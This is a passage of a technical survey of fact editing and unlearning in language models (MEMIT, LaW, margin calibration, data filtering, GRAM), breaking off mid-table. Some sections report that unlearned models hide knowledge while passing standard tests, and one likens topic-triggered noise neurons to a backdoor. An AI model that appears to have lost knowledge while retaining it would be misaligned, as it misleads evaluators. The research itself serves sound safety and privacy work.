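An MLP layer contains two matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the model's internal state at a token into a long vector k, called the key. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the internal state. The key can be read as standing for "James Gobbo" or "James Gobbo resides in", and the value as pushing the internal state towards "Toorak". Changing a fact then means changing the value that W returns for one key.

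In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers that GPT-J-6B uses to recall facts. They gave the model 501 true statements and added noise to the subject's name until the model could no longer give the answer. They then restored parts of the internal state to see which ones brought the answer back. MLP layers 3 to 8 played a large role at the last token of the subject's name.

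Their editing method, MEMIT, therefore takes the key at "Gobbo", before the model has processed "resides in". That key is the same whether the question concerns his home or his job, and attention layers later pick out the relevant part of the value. Wang and colleagues' method takes the key at the last token of the prompt, "in", where the internal state can reflect both the subject and the relation.

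### The least-squares edit

Let K be a matrix whose columns are all the keys that a layer stores, and M the matrix of their values. MEMIT assumes that pretraining chose the weights W₀ that minimise the squared error ‖WK − M‖², the sum of the squares of all its entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W₀KKᵀ = MKᵀ

Now add new keys Kₑ, which should return new values Mₑ. The weights W₀ + Δ that best fit the old and new pairs together must satisfy

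(W₀ + Δ)(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ) = MKᵀ + MₑKₑᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves an equation in Δ alone, with the solution

Δ = RKₑᵀ(KKᵀ + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹

where R = Mₑ − W₀Kₑ is the gap between the values an editor wants and those the layer returns now. Nobody knows which keys pretraining stored, but the formula needs only KKᵀ, which records how heavily the keys use each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it by running ordinary text through the model, then multiply the average by a number λ that sets how much the old associations count.

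The formula is easier to interpret for a single fact with key k and gap r. If C = KKᵀ and s = kᵀC⁻¹k, the edit moves the output for k by s/(1 + s) of the gap, or 80 percent if s is 4. s is large when ordinary text rarely uses the direction of k. The output for another input b shifts by r × kᵀC⁻¹b / (1 + s). In a gradient step, the shift depends on the plain dot product of the two inputs, whereas here C⁻¹ reduces the effect of overlap in directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

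MEMIT finds the target values by gradient descent on the model's internal state, and changes the weights only when it solves the equation. It also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J-6B, the first of the six layers makes a sixth of the change, the next makes a fifth of what remains, and so on.

An editor can erase a fact by making the end-of-text token the new answer, so the model stops after "James Gobbo resides in". Unlike the reversed loss, this objective has a lowest value, and the gap R shrinks as the output approaches its target. Wang and colleagues object that the edit writes a new association for every fact it removes, which may use up capacity that other abilities need.

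MEMIT was built to insert facts. When Meng and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 false ones into GPT-J-6B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9 percent of cases. A measure of variety in the model's writing fell only from 622 to 620, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts cut it to 294. MEMIT did more damage to knowledge of similar subjects. The true answer was still the more probable one on 73.7 percent of questions about them, down from 83.5 percent before the edits.

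### Disturbing the answers within a limit

Wang and colleagues designed LaW (Large Scale Washing) to remove facts without inserting anything. Ideally, they would refit W to every stored pair except the unwanted ones, as retraining would do to such a memory. They lack the stored values, so they look for a Δ that changes the outputs for the target keys, K_w, a great deal and the outputs for all keys only a little.

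They first wrote this as minimising ‖ΔK‖² − γ‖ΔK_w‖², where γ sets the balance. But doubling Δ multiplies both terms by four. The lowest value is therefore either zero, with no change at all, or minus infinity, depending on γ. The version they use fixes a limit β instead:

maximise ‖ΔK_w‖² subject to ‖ΔK‖² / ‖K‖² ≤ β

KKᵀ is estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia texts. Like training on the reversed loss, this maximisation rewards moving away from the old output without specifying a new one, but here the limit stops it.

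LaW's edited weights do not approximate the refitted memory. Wang and colleagues do not know the stored values for the target keys, so they assume that the layer currently returns them exactly. Under that assumption, the target pairs add no error to the original fit. Leaving them out would not change W as long as the remaining keys still determine it, so the refitted layer would still return the old answers. LaW disturbs those answers. When prompted for the language Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes, the edited GPT-2 XL produced "iban chat", although a retrained model would probably still produce "Portuguese".

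### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys have two components and the layer returns a single number, so Δ is a pair (x, y). In ordinary text, the first component has an average square of 1 and the second has an average square of 0.01. The average squared disturbance to ordinary text is then x² + 0.01y². Let the limit on this disturbance be 0.01.

| Target key | Best change (x, y) | Disturbance to ordinary text | Disturbance to the target |
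|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the common direction | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.8, 0.6), partly overlapping | (0.013, 0.99) | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| (0, 1), the rare direction | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 1 |

A weight edit cannot disturb a fact whose key lies in the common direction more than it disturbs ordinary text. It can disturb a fact whose key lies in the rare direction 100 times as much with the same effect on ordinary text. The key that partly overlaps the common direction is still fairly easy to disturb, because the best edit acts almost entirely on its rare component.

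### Why the starting point matters

With many facts to remove, the exact solution has an awkward property. Each row δ of Δ adds δK_wK_wᵀδᵀ to the disturbance of the targets and uses up δKKᵀδᵀ of the allowance. The ratio of the two is highest when δ points along a particular vector v, the generalised eigenvector with the largest μ in

K_wK_wᵀv = μKKᵀv

Using any of the allowance on another direction adds less to the total disturbance, so at the optimum every row of Δ points along v. Suppose the targets in the example are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Splitting the allowance equally disturbs them by 0.005 and 0.5, a total of 0.505. Using all of it on the rare direction raises the total to 1 but leaves the first fact untouched.

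This may explain why LaW depends on its starting point. Wang and colleagues start the optimisation from MEMIT's solution for the end-of-text edit. With β at 0.2, GPT-2 XL then answered 0.1 percent of the targeted zsRE facts and 13 percent of the CounterFactual ones. When they started from small random numbers instead, with the same β, it still answered 88 percent and 92 percent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the random start led to a local optimum. But the exact problem has no inferior local optima, because every solution except the best can be improved by turning it gradually towards v. Optimising from a random start may instead move the solution towards the single direction v and leave most facts alone, while MEMIT's solution already changes the output for each fact, and a short optimisation preserves most of that change. This is an inference from the formula, as they did not report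 how the disturbance was distributed among the facts. An optimiser that had hardly moved from its tiny random start would also have left most facts in place.

### Results on the Wikipedia facts

The table shows the percentage of known Wiki-Latest facts each model could still state afterwards, and its average score on LAMBADA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy.

| | GPT-2 XL: facts left | GPT-2 XL: score | GPT-J-6B: facts left | GPT-J-6B: score |
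|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 51 | 100 | 66 |
| MEMIT | 30 | 50 | 25 | 64 |
| LaW | 19 | 48 | 14 | 63 |

The reversed loss had reduced both models to about 17 on these tests. LaW also preserved fluency, as the logarithm of perplexity on educational web pages rose only from 2.66 to 2.75 for GPT-2 XL and from 2.31 to 2.42 for GPT-J-6B. On 1,000 other Wikipedia facts, GPT-2 XL's answers overlapped slightly less with the correct ones, at 0.074 compared with 0.085 before. (The paper's main table gives LaW's score on GPT-J-6B as 64, but the three separate test scores average 63.)

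LaW's lead over MEMIT comes partly from a step that MEMIT could also use. Before editing each layer, LaW checks which facts remain in the model and targets only those. Without this check, LaW left 24 percent of the facts in GPT-2 XL, so the check accounts for nearly half of its lead. The check also lowered test scores by about one point.

More than 5,000 facts survived LaW in each model, probably in part because each matrix can hold only a limited number of exact edits. In GPT-2 XL, keys have 6,400 components, so a single matrix can map at most 6,400 linearly independent keys to freely chosen values, and MEMIT can only approximate the desired values when it edits 26,896 facts. The choice of λ also matters, because a larger λ protects ordinary text more strongly but weakens each edit. For GPT-2 XL, Wang and colleagues set MEMIT's λ to 20,000 for zsRE and 100,000 for Wiki-Latest.

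They also varied the limit β in GPT-2 XL on the smaller collections. In the first four rows below, β is a multiple of the disturbance that MEMIT's own solution causes, with a default of 1.1. The figures are percentages for CounterFactual.

| Limit | Facts left | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × MEMIT's disturbance | 12.7 | 49.1 |
| 1.1 × | 10.9 | 48.8 |
| 1.2 × | 9.7 | 47.7 |
| 1.5 × | 6.6 | 46.0 |
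| Fixed at 0.1 | 43.2 | 50.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 12.6 | 48.3 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 2.4 | 38.5 |

A looser limit removes more facts but damages reasoning more. On zsRE, a limit of 1.5 times MEMIT's disturbance and a fixed limit of 0.5 both removed every fact, but the reasoning score was 50.1 with the first and 37.5 with the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that each layer needs its own limit.

LaW works only on facts written as triplets, so using it on a novel or a set of private emails would first require extracting triplets from the text. It also lacks a working version for Llama. When Wang and colleagues adapted MEMIT to Llama-2-7B, no more than 75 percent of the edits succeeded, compared with over 96 percent on the two older models. They suspected that the choice of layers, λ, or the text used to estimate KKᵀ caused the drop, but did not investigate further.

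### What thousands of edits do to a model

MEMIT handles many facts best when it solves for all of them at once. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted 10,000 CounterFactual facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Editing success and performance on a sentiment test held up when MEMIT inserted the facts in a single batch, but both collapsed within 2,000 edits when it inserted them one at a time. The same happened with AlphaEdit, a variant that confines changes to the null space of ordinary keys, meaning the directions those keys hardly use.

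Liu and colleagues trace the difference to the growth of the weights:

- **One edit at a time.** MEMIT solves for each new fact without regard to earlier edits. The updates stay about the same size, so in the worst case the total grows in proportion to the number of edits, t.
- **With earlier keys in the equation.** The matrix that the formula inverts grows with every edit. The update for edit t shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the total grows at most like log t.
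- **All edits at once.** The sum of gaps times keys and the sum of keys times keys both grow in proportion to t. Their ratio stays within a fixed bound.

The logistic-regression theorem gives the same growth rates, linear for gradient ascent and logarithmic for NPO. These rates are upper limits that assume keys and gaps of bounded size. Near collapse, the growing weights enlarge the gaps, so growth speeds up.

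Liu and colleagues derived a rule for adding one fact at a time that gives exactly the same weights as a single batch, if the editor keeps the original weights and treats each layer independently. Such a rule would suit deletion requests that arrive over months. They tested it on Qwen3-8B with CounterFactual. As the number of edits rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of successful edits fell from 98.8 to 91.3 percent and MMLU fell from 72.5 to 70.5. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by about a fifth, from 11.3 to 8.8 percent. *BetaEdit* (2026), by three of the same researchers, also reports 10,000 successive edits without corrupting the model, using a null-space constraint on earlier edits.

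It is less clear why repeated edits ruin a model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) applied 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in rounds of 100 and found that the collapse coincided with damage to the dominant directions of the weight matrices. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) points instead to the directions in which the model's internal states normally vary very little. A small edit there is large relative to the usual signal, and repeated edits compound the effect. If that is right, changes along the rare directions, which seem to do little harm in the two-dimensional example, may be more harmful than an average over ordinary text suggests.

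Standard tests can also miss the damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, used MEMIT to insert 1,000 CounterFactual facts into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in batches of 100. Its MMLU score fell only from 62.8 to 60.5 percent. But its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 percent on questions about facts that the edits had not touched, when each question came with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document. Random changes to the weights that cut the MMLU score to 37 percent harmed the model's judgement of conflicting evidence less.

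In tests of other models and methods, Mistral-7B edited with MEMIT and Qwen edited with AlphaEdit both fell to about chance on MMLU under published settings, although every inserted fact still counted as a success. These edits taught the models false answers, and it is unclear whether erasing facts does the same harm.

### Erasing facts from newer models

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether editing methods can remove facts by replacing answers with refusals such as "I don't know". The test removed 40 questions about world knowledge from Llama-2-7B-chat, whose answers originally had an overlap of 0.82 with the correct ones. MEMIT ruined the model as thoroughly as gradient ascent did, leaving an overlap of 0.01 on retained questions. AlphaEdit left an overlap of 0.08 on the forgotten questions and 0.69 on the retained ones, compared with 0.30 and 0.62 for gradient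 ascent with a retain loss.

AlphaEdit did much worse on facts that Llama had learned in a short round of added training, scoring only 0.25 on the retained questions. Some of the edited model's answers were also odd, such as the single word "times".

Because many questions can share one refusal, Li and colleagues also merged several questions into a single edit. With 80 questions merged into 16 edits, MEMIT did about as well as AlphaEdit. Li and colleagues attribute MEMIT's earlier failure to the number of edits, but Wang and colleagues used it on 26,896 facts without ruining GPT-2 XL. MEMIT may have failed earlier because its settings suited Llama poorly, or because it was used to teach the model a whole refusal instead of one token.

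*ZeroUnlearn* is a closer comparison because it used the end-of-text token to remove 1,000 CounterFactual facts from a three-billion-weight Llama-3.2. The first two columns show the average probability, in percent, that the model assigned to the removed answers for the original and reworded prompts.

| Method | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Accuracy on neighbouring facts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
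| None | 22 | 20 | 21 | 13 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | over 1,000 |
| MEMIT | 14 | 14 | 18 | 13 |
| AlphaEdit | 1 | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| ZeroUnlearn, gradient version | 0 | 5 | 12 | 13 |

Here MEMIT left the model fluent but removed little of the targeted knowledge. Methods that erased the facts more thoroughly also damaged more neighbouring knowledge, though none of the editors did nearly as much damage as gradient ascent. On zsRE, all three editors lowered the probability of the answers only from 34 percent to between 25 and 30 percent.

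The last row uses gradient descent because ZeroUnlearn's direct formula suits only small forget sets. The formula removes from the layer's output every direction that the old answers used. Each fact can take up one direction, and this model's internal states have only 3,072 dimensions, so fifty facts leave almost all of them free but tens of thousands could use them all. The gradient version avoids this limit by constraining the keys instead, and it still converges because its squared-error objective has a minimum.

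*Nullify* (2026) keeps the direct calculation but applies it to the model's activations during use. For questions about the forget set, it steers the activations away from the old answers, but only along directions not used for retained knowledge. Like REDaCT, it leaves the weights unchanged, so they still contain the facts.

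## Whether the facts are removed or only suppressed

Methods that change a model's weights aim to remove the facts, unlike methods that steer the model during use, but a low score on the forget set cannot show that the facts are gone. A model that answers every question with "at" scores zero, and so does a fluent model that has learned to reply "I don't know" while its weights still hold the facts.

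In July 2026 tests by Yin and colleagues, one model lost all its measured utility but still kept the facts it was meant to forget. The researchers used fourteen methods to make a one-billion-weight Llama-3.2 forget 10 percent of TOFU's authors. The PDU method scored by far the best on the average of four forgetting measures, at 0.02, where 0 is perfect, but its model's utility was 0.000. The researchers then tried to recover the removed material from all fourteen models. The PDU model's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.43, slightly above the average of 0.41.

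### The answer margin

A better measure of forgetting has to look at the right answer's standing among its rivals. For an answer word y, Yin and colleagues define the margin as

m = log p(y) − log max p(v)

where the maximum runs over every token v other than y. This equals the right word's logit minus the highest wrong one, which is Garg and colleagues' gap with the sign reversed. For "Toorak" and "Melbourne" it starts at 5 − 4 = 1. A positive margin means that the right word is still the model's first choice.

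The margin shows whether the model still prefers the original answer, which that answer's probability alone may not. Suppose unlearning has cut the probability of "Toorak" to 0.04. If "Melbourne" now has a probability of 0.84, the margin is about −3 and the model writes "Melbourne". If the remaining probability is instead spread over hundreds of words, none above 0.02, the margin is at least about 0.7 and the model still writes "Toorak".

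Even a retrained model is confident about words such as "is" and "of", so the researchers take the margin at the position in each answer where the model is least certain, then average over the forget set. That position may not be where the fact appears, and they present the measure only as a proxy. Still, models with higher margins later gave more of the removed answers again, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.91 across three sizes of Llama-3.

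The table gives average margins for some of the methods after the models forgot 10 percent of TOFU's authors.

| | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | −4.0 | −4.2 | −4.9 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | −2.3 | −1.6 | −5.4 |
| NPO | −2.0 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| RMU | −1.2 | −1.7 | −3.6 |
| SimNPO | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| UNDIAL | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

A margin of −4.0 means that the strongest wrong word is typically about 55 times as probable as the right one. After NPO on the smallest model, it is only about 8 times as probable. The margin stayed above the retrained model's in 41 of the 42 combinations of fourteen methods and three models. The exception was gradient ascent with a retain loss on the largest model, where the margin fell below that level only because the model had collapsed.

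### Why training settles short of the retrained model

NPO's gradient against a word shrinks as the word becomes improbable. The retain loss produces an opposing gradient, because the forget and retain sets share much of their wording. In TOFU, about 44 percent of the distinct two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set, so making a forgotten answer less likely also disturbs sentences that the model should keep. Training settles where the two gradients cancel.

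When NPO is combined with a retain loss, training can settle at a probability well above the one a retrained model would give. In an example with invented numbers, a one-word answer has an original probability of 0.9, NPO uses β = 1, and the retain loss pulls the word's logit upwards with a constant strength of 0.05. NPO's downward push balances this pull when the word's probability is about 0.024. If a retrained model would give the word 0.005, NPO has stopped at nearly five times that level. At 0.005 its push is only 0.011, so the pull would have to weaken to less than a quarter of its strength for training to get that far. More steps would only bring the model closer to the same balance point. Plain gradient ascent has no such point, so it pushes the probability below the retrained model's level and the model collapses.

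Yin and colleagues turn this into a theorem, but the theorem assumes the crucial part, namely that the retain loss keeps the right answers above some minimum level. What they can establish without the assumption comes from a simple inequality. The strongest rival cannot have more probability than is left over, so

m ≥ log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the right word. If the average of the right-hand side already exceeds the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model must have stopped short. This holds in 34 of the 42 cases. In seven of the other eight, the bound is too loose to settle the matter, but the measured margin was still above the retrained model's.

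The fading push cannot be the whole explanation either, because gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, PDU and UNDIAL all keep pushing after a word has become improbable, and 11 of their 12 cases also stopped short. The retain loss is the more likely common cause, though nobody has derived the result for these methods.

Seven of the fourteen methods are versions of NPO that their designers strengthened to stop facts from returning. On the smallest model, they did no better than plain NPO. Overlap with the removed answers afterwards averaged 0.41 for the seven and 0.35 for plain NPO.

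### Pushing past that point

The proposed correction, Margin Calibration, adds a push that depends on the margin instead of the probability. For each answer word the added loss is

(1/κ) log(1 + exp(κ(m − m_ref)))

where m_ref is the retrained model's margin for that word and κ is 5. The push from this loss is at 99 percent of its full strength when the margin is 1 above the retrained model's, at half strength when the two are equal, and below 1 percent when the margin is 1 lower. Unlike gradient ascent, it has somewhere to stop. A second added term penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies. The whole correction takes 80 training steps on a model that has already undergone unlearning, and the original method's own loss keeps running.

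It made the facts harder to recover. On the smallest model, average overlap with the removed answers after the recovery attempt fell from 0.41 to 0.18, and it fell for all fourteen methods. But average model utility also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11. Thirteen of the fourteen models lost utility, and the other, the PDU model, already had none. On the larger models, MMLU stayed within 0.03 of its previous value for eleven of the fourteen methods, so the damage was mostly to knowledge close to the forget set. On the smallest model, MMLU also fell towards chance for three of the fourteen.

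Yin and colleagues varied parts of the method to test whether better engineering could remove this damage. They concluded that some of it is avoidable, but that the rest comes from the pressure needed to push the model past the retrained model's level.

The calibration method also overshoots badly. On the smallest model, the average margin ended about 31 below the retrained model's, far past the point where the added push fades. This is presumably because pushing down thousands of words through shared weights lowers many of them further than their own targets require. Only two of the fourteen corrected models passed TOFU's test of similarity to the retrained model, although none of the uncorrected ones did.

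Overshooting also matters for privacy. Researchers use membership tests to guess whether a text was in a model's training data, and a score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. For SimNPO, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.13 after the correction because the removed texts had become so improbable to the model that they stood out. Reversing the test's verdicts would give a score of 0.87, so the test could still be used to identify those texts.

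Margin Calibration takes its targets from a retrained model. A variant for developers who don't have a retrained model takes them from the model as it was before unlearning. This variant protected against the return of facts nearly as well, but average utility fell further, to 0.07.

### Anthropic's study of 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied knowledge from pretraining rather than facts about TOFU's invented authors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material behind WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

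Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a news report in Spanish, describes a test of 23 models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. On the standard scoring, the models' accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general abilities held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

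To find out how the scores had dropped, they compared individual neurons before and after unlearning. An MLP neuron corresponds to one component of the layer's key vector. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by the strength of its activation, to the model's internal state. The methods fell into two groups:

- **Noise on the topic.** Certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text and stayed weak on other text. Their output disrupts the calculation of the answer whenever the topic comes up. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular kind of input sets off. The methods with the best standard scores work this way.
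- **Suppression near the output.** With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it in the last ones. The damage extends to unrelated text.

The Chinese article *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the methods that suppress answers near the output strengthened neurons that are active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50, and by up to several hundred with TAR. This helps explain the wider damage, because changes to these neurons affect every sentence. Suppression near the output also fits the NPO model that Xu and colleagues decoded, which lost the question's topic only in its later layers.

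The noise methods pass general tests because questions on subjects like history never trigger the noise. But the neurons respond to cybersecurity text in general, so the noise would presumably also disrupt answers about protecting a network.

The figure of 14 out of 23 models is limited evidence that the facts remain. Ranking the right answer first among four is a weaker ability than explaining it, and a model that had never seen the material would pick some right answers by elimination. Infobae also points out that the study did not test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack. The other nine models may not have forgotten the facts either, since a method can scramble how a model ranks answers without erasing the knowledge behind the ranking. Still, getting most of the formerly correct answers right is well above the quarter expected by chance.

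Other work suggests the same. *Erase or Hide?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that widely used unlearning methods create neurons whose negative influence hides the knowledge without removing it. Microsoft Research reported in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) that models can appear to have forgotten information on standard tests but still disclose it in other circumstances. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently certify that a method in use has removed knowledge rather than concealed it.

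### Why suppression is the easier solution

Suppose a small network must report two attributes, A and B, but stores both in a single number, h = a − b. One output reports A when h is positive, and another reports B when h is negative. The network is then trained to stop reporting B while still reporting A. Erasing h would turn off both outputs, so the retain loss penalizes it. Raising the threshold of B's output until h can never reach it turns off only that output, and h still carries the information about B. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that in small networks with this kind of overlap, a linear edit that removes B's direction also removes A's, while a nonlinear output can suppress B and spare A.

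Facts in a language model can share neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found a neuron in an eight-billion-weight Llama model that contributes the word "John" both to the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and to the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. Removing that neuron's contribution to make the model forget the tool would also weaken its answer about the Gospel.

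The usual combination of a forget loss and a retain loss therefore favours suppression. It trains the model to score low on the forget set and behave as before elsewhere, and a threshold near the output achieves both more easily than taking apart neurons that other facts use. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that erased the hazardous knowledge might do worse on today's tests, because those tests also check that related abilities survive.

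### The price of deeper removal

A developer who wants the facts gone from the weights has to keep training against them after the model has stopped stating them. Margin Calibration is a small trial of this, and it more than halved the remaining utility with 400 questions to forget. With tens of thousands of facts, the updates overlap far more, and the extra training changes weights that many other facts and skills depend on.

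The trade-off may not be fixed. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that covered the Anthropic study, notes that the study's results concern particular models and methods and do not prove complete removal impossible. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes a more selective method. Before calculating each update, it removes the directions that are common among a layer's inputs and those that are common among the gradients at its output, so the update acts only on what is specific to the unwanted facts. In the idealised case where 26,896 updates add up along one shared direction, this would remove the shared part and keep the separate parts. The paper reports lasting removal without disruption to general performance, but its tests covered only the facts behind WMDP, a small part of what a developer would have to remove.

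## Models trained without the facts

Since 2025, researchers have trained several models, some about as large as GPT-J-6B, on data that leaves out a chosen body of knowledge. Like a retrained model, these can be used to tell how much of the damage comes from missing facts and how much from the removal.

### Leaving hazardous biology out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages, and tried to keep out the biology that WMDP tests. They used a larger language model to extract specialised terms from 15,231 papers on it and build a blocklist of 6,178. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, which removed about 35 million documents, or 8.4 percent, from the main training phase. The weak filter did the same in that phase, but in a final phase of 50 billion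 tokens a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The table gives scores in percent. Guessing would score 25 on both biology tests.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choosing among four answers | 43 | 35 | 34 |
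| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36 | 24 | 27 |
| MMLU | 45 | 43 | 45 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76 | 76 | 77 |
| LAMBADA | 47 | 47 | 54 |
| HellaSwag | 56 | 56 | 56 |

The two filtered models differ only in the text used in the final training phase, yet their LAMBADA scores are seven points apart, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence about the effect of the missing biology. No model in the table collapsed as GPT-J-6B did after training on the reversed loss to remove 40,182 facts, even though thirty-five million documents surely contain many more facts than that.

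The filtered models lacked knowledge of hazardous biology, but they could still read and use a text about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on the subject and put a paper's abstract containing the answer before each one. The filtered models did well on these questions.

### What goes missing with a subject

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They used a classifier to mark individual medical tokens rather than dropping whole documents. In one version, training ignored the loss on those tokens. In another, it also replaced them with a placeholder. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. On MMLU, their scores fell slightly in the neighbouring subject of biology and did not fall in other sciences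 or the humanities.

Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, rated the filtered models' answers to common health questions about four times less coherent than the unfiltered model's. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and ended by repeating the word "bacteria". These models were not trained on a reversed loss. A small model that has hardly seen medical words cannot write about cysts, so repetitive nonsense about a forgotten subject does not by itself prove that a removal procedure damaged the model.

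Scattered facts are different, because a model that has never read about James Gobbo can still write a sensible sentence about where he lives. The filtered models also answered ordinary instructions about as well as the unfiltered model. In the ReLearn study, by contrast, gradient ascent made answers unreadable, even to questions the model was supposed to keep answering.

Rathi and Radford then taught the models to decline health questions. The version with placeholders learned this better than the unfiltered model. It refused new health questions twice as often and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it has not.

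Actively suppressing knowledge during pretraining, rather than only leaving text out, brings back some of the familiar side effects. *DETER* (2026) suppresses medical knowledge in models with up to about one billion weights. The suppression spilled over into biology, and limiting it to medical tokens reduced the spillover but made the medical knowledge easier to restore. Leaving data out has also caused narrow losses outside language. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers who left viral proteins out of a protein model's training data made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse for other proteins.

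### GRAM: a subject that can be taken out later

Filtering produces one model with one fixed gap. A developer who wants a version with virology for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for everyone else has to train twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a company that collaborated with Anthropic on the project. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small groups of extra neurons to every MLP layer, one group for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is

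h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the ordinary MLP layer, the other Eᵢ are the added modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if the part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The ordinary layer is always on. Training then depends on the kind of text in each batch:

1. On general text, the model trains its ordinary weights. In a fraction of batches (a fifth in the main experiment), it also switches on and trains one module chosen at random, so that ordinary performance does not depend on which modules are present.
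2. On virology text, the model uses its ordinary weights and the virology module together to predict the next token. The module always learns from the result. The ordinary weights learn from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
3. After training, the developer deletes the virology module or leaves it in.

The knowledge collects mostly in the module because it learns from every virology batch. The fraction in step 2 sets the trade-off. If the ordinary weights learned from all virology text, the model would know the subject better, but deleting the module would remove less of that knowledge.

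Roland and colleagues score a model by how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well. A score of 0.6 means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60 percent of its training. They first used two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, and gave four topics their own modules in a model with 26 million weights. With one topic switched on, GRAM and a model trained on filtered data both scored 0.99 on that topic. On one of the topics switched off, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model 0.65. On the remaining stories, they scored 0.94 and 0.96. Even a model that had never read a story about deadlines could predict one quite well, because most of the words in such a story are ordinary English.

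The main test used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules removed the subjects about as well as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's. The test also included MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly on the unwanted text. MaxEnt also did little harm to general performance, but about half a million tokens of further training on each subject undid most of its effect. GRAM and filtering both resisted this further training.

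One GRAM run used about as much computation as one ordinary run. Filtering took five runs to produce the same five combinations of subjects, while GRAM's four modules allow sixteen combinations. GRAM also did better when half the training text had no subject label. It scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lose, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat unlabelled virology as general text.

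GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to five billion weights, and removal was stronger in larger models when compared with an ordinary model. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models. Nearly all the evidence is prediction error on text, which is a weak measure of multi-step reasoning.

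### Missing facts about everyone and everything

Filtering and GRAM both remove knowledge of a particular subject, whereas the Wiki-Latest facts that Wang and colleagues removed were spread over thousands of people and places. Two other experiments come closer to removing scattered facts like these.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in their training documents with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name keeps the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model can follow a story without learning who it is about. The replacement software missed an estimated 13 percent of names, mostly rare ones. The researchers trained pairs of models with 135 million to three billion weights, and the models in each pair differed only in whether their training text contained placeholders.

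The models trained on placeholders answered factual questions almost at random without supporting text, but outscored their counterparts trained with the facts when given it. The table shows scores in percent for the pair with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Task, with the evidence supplied | Ordinary model | Model without names |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 50 | 57 |
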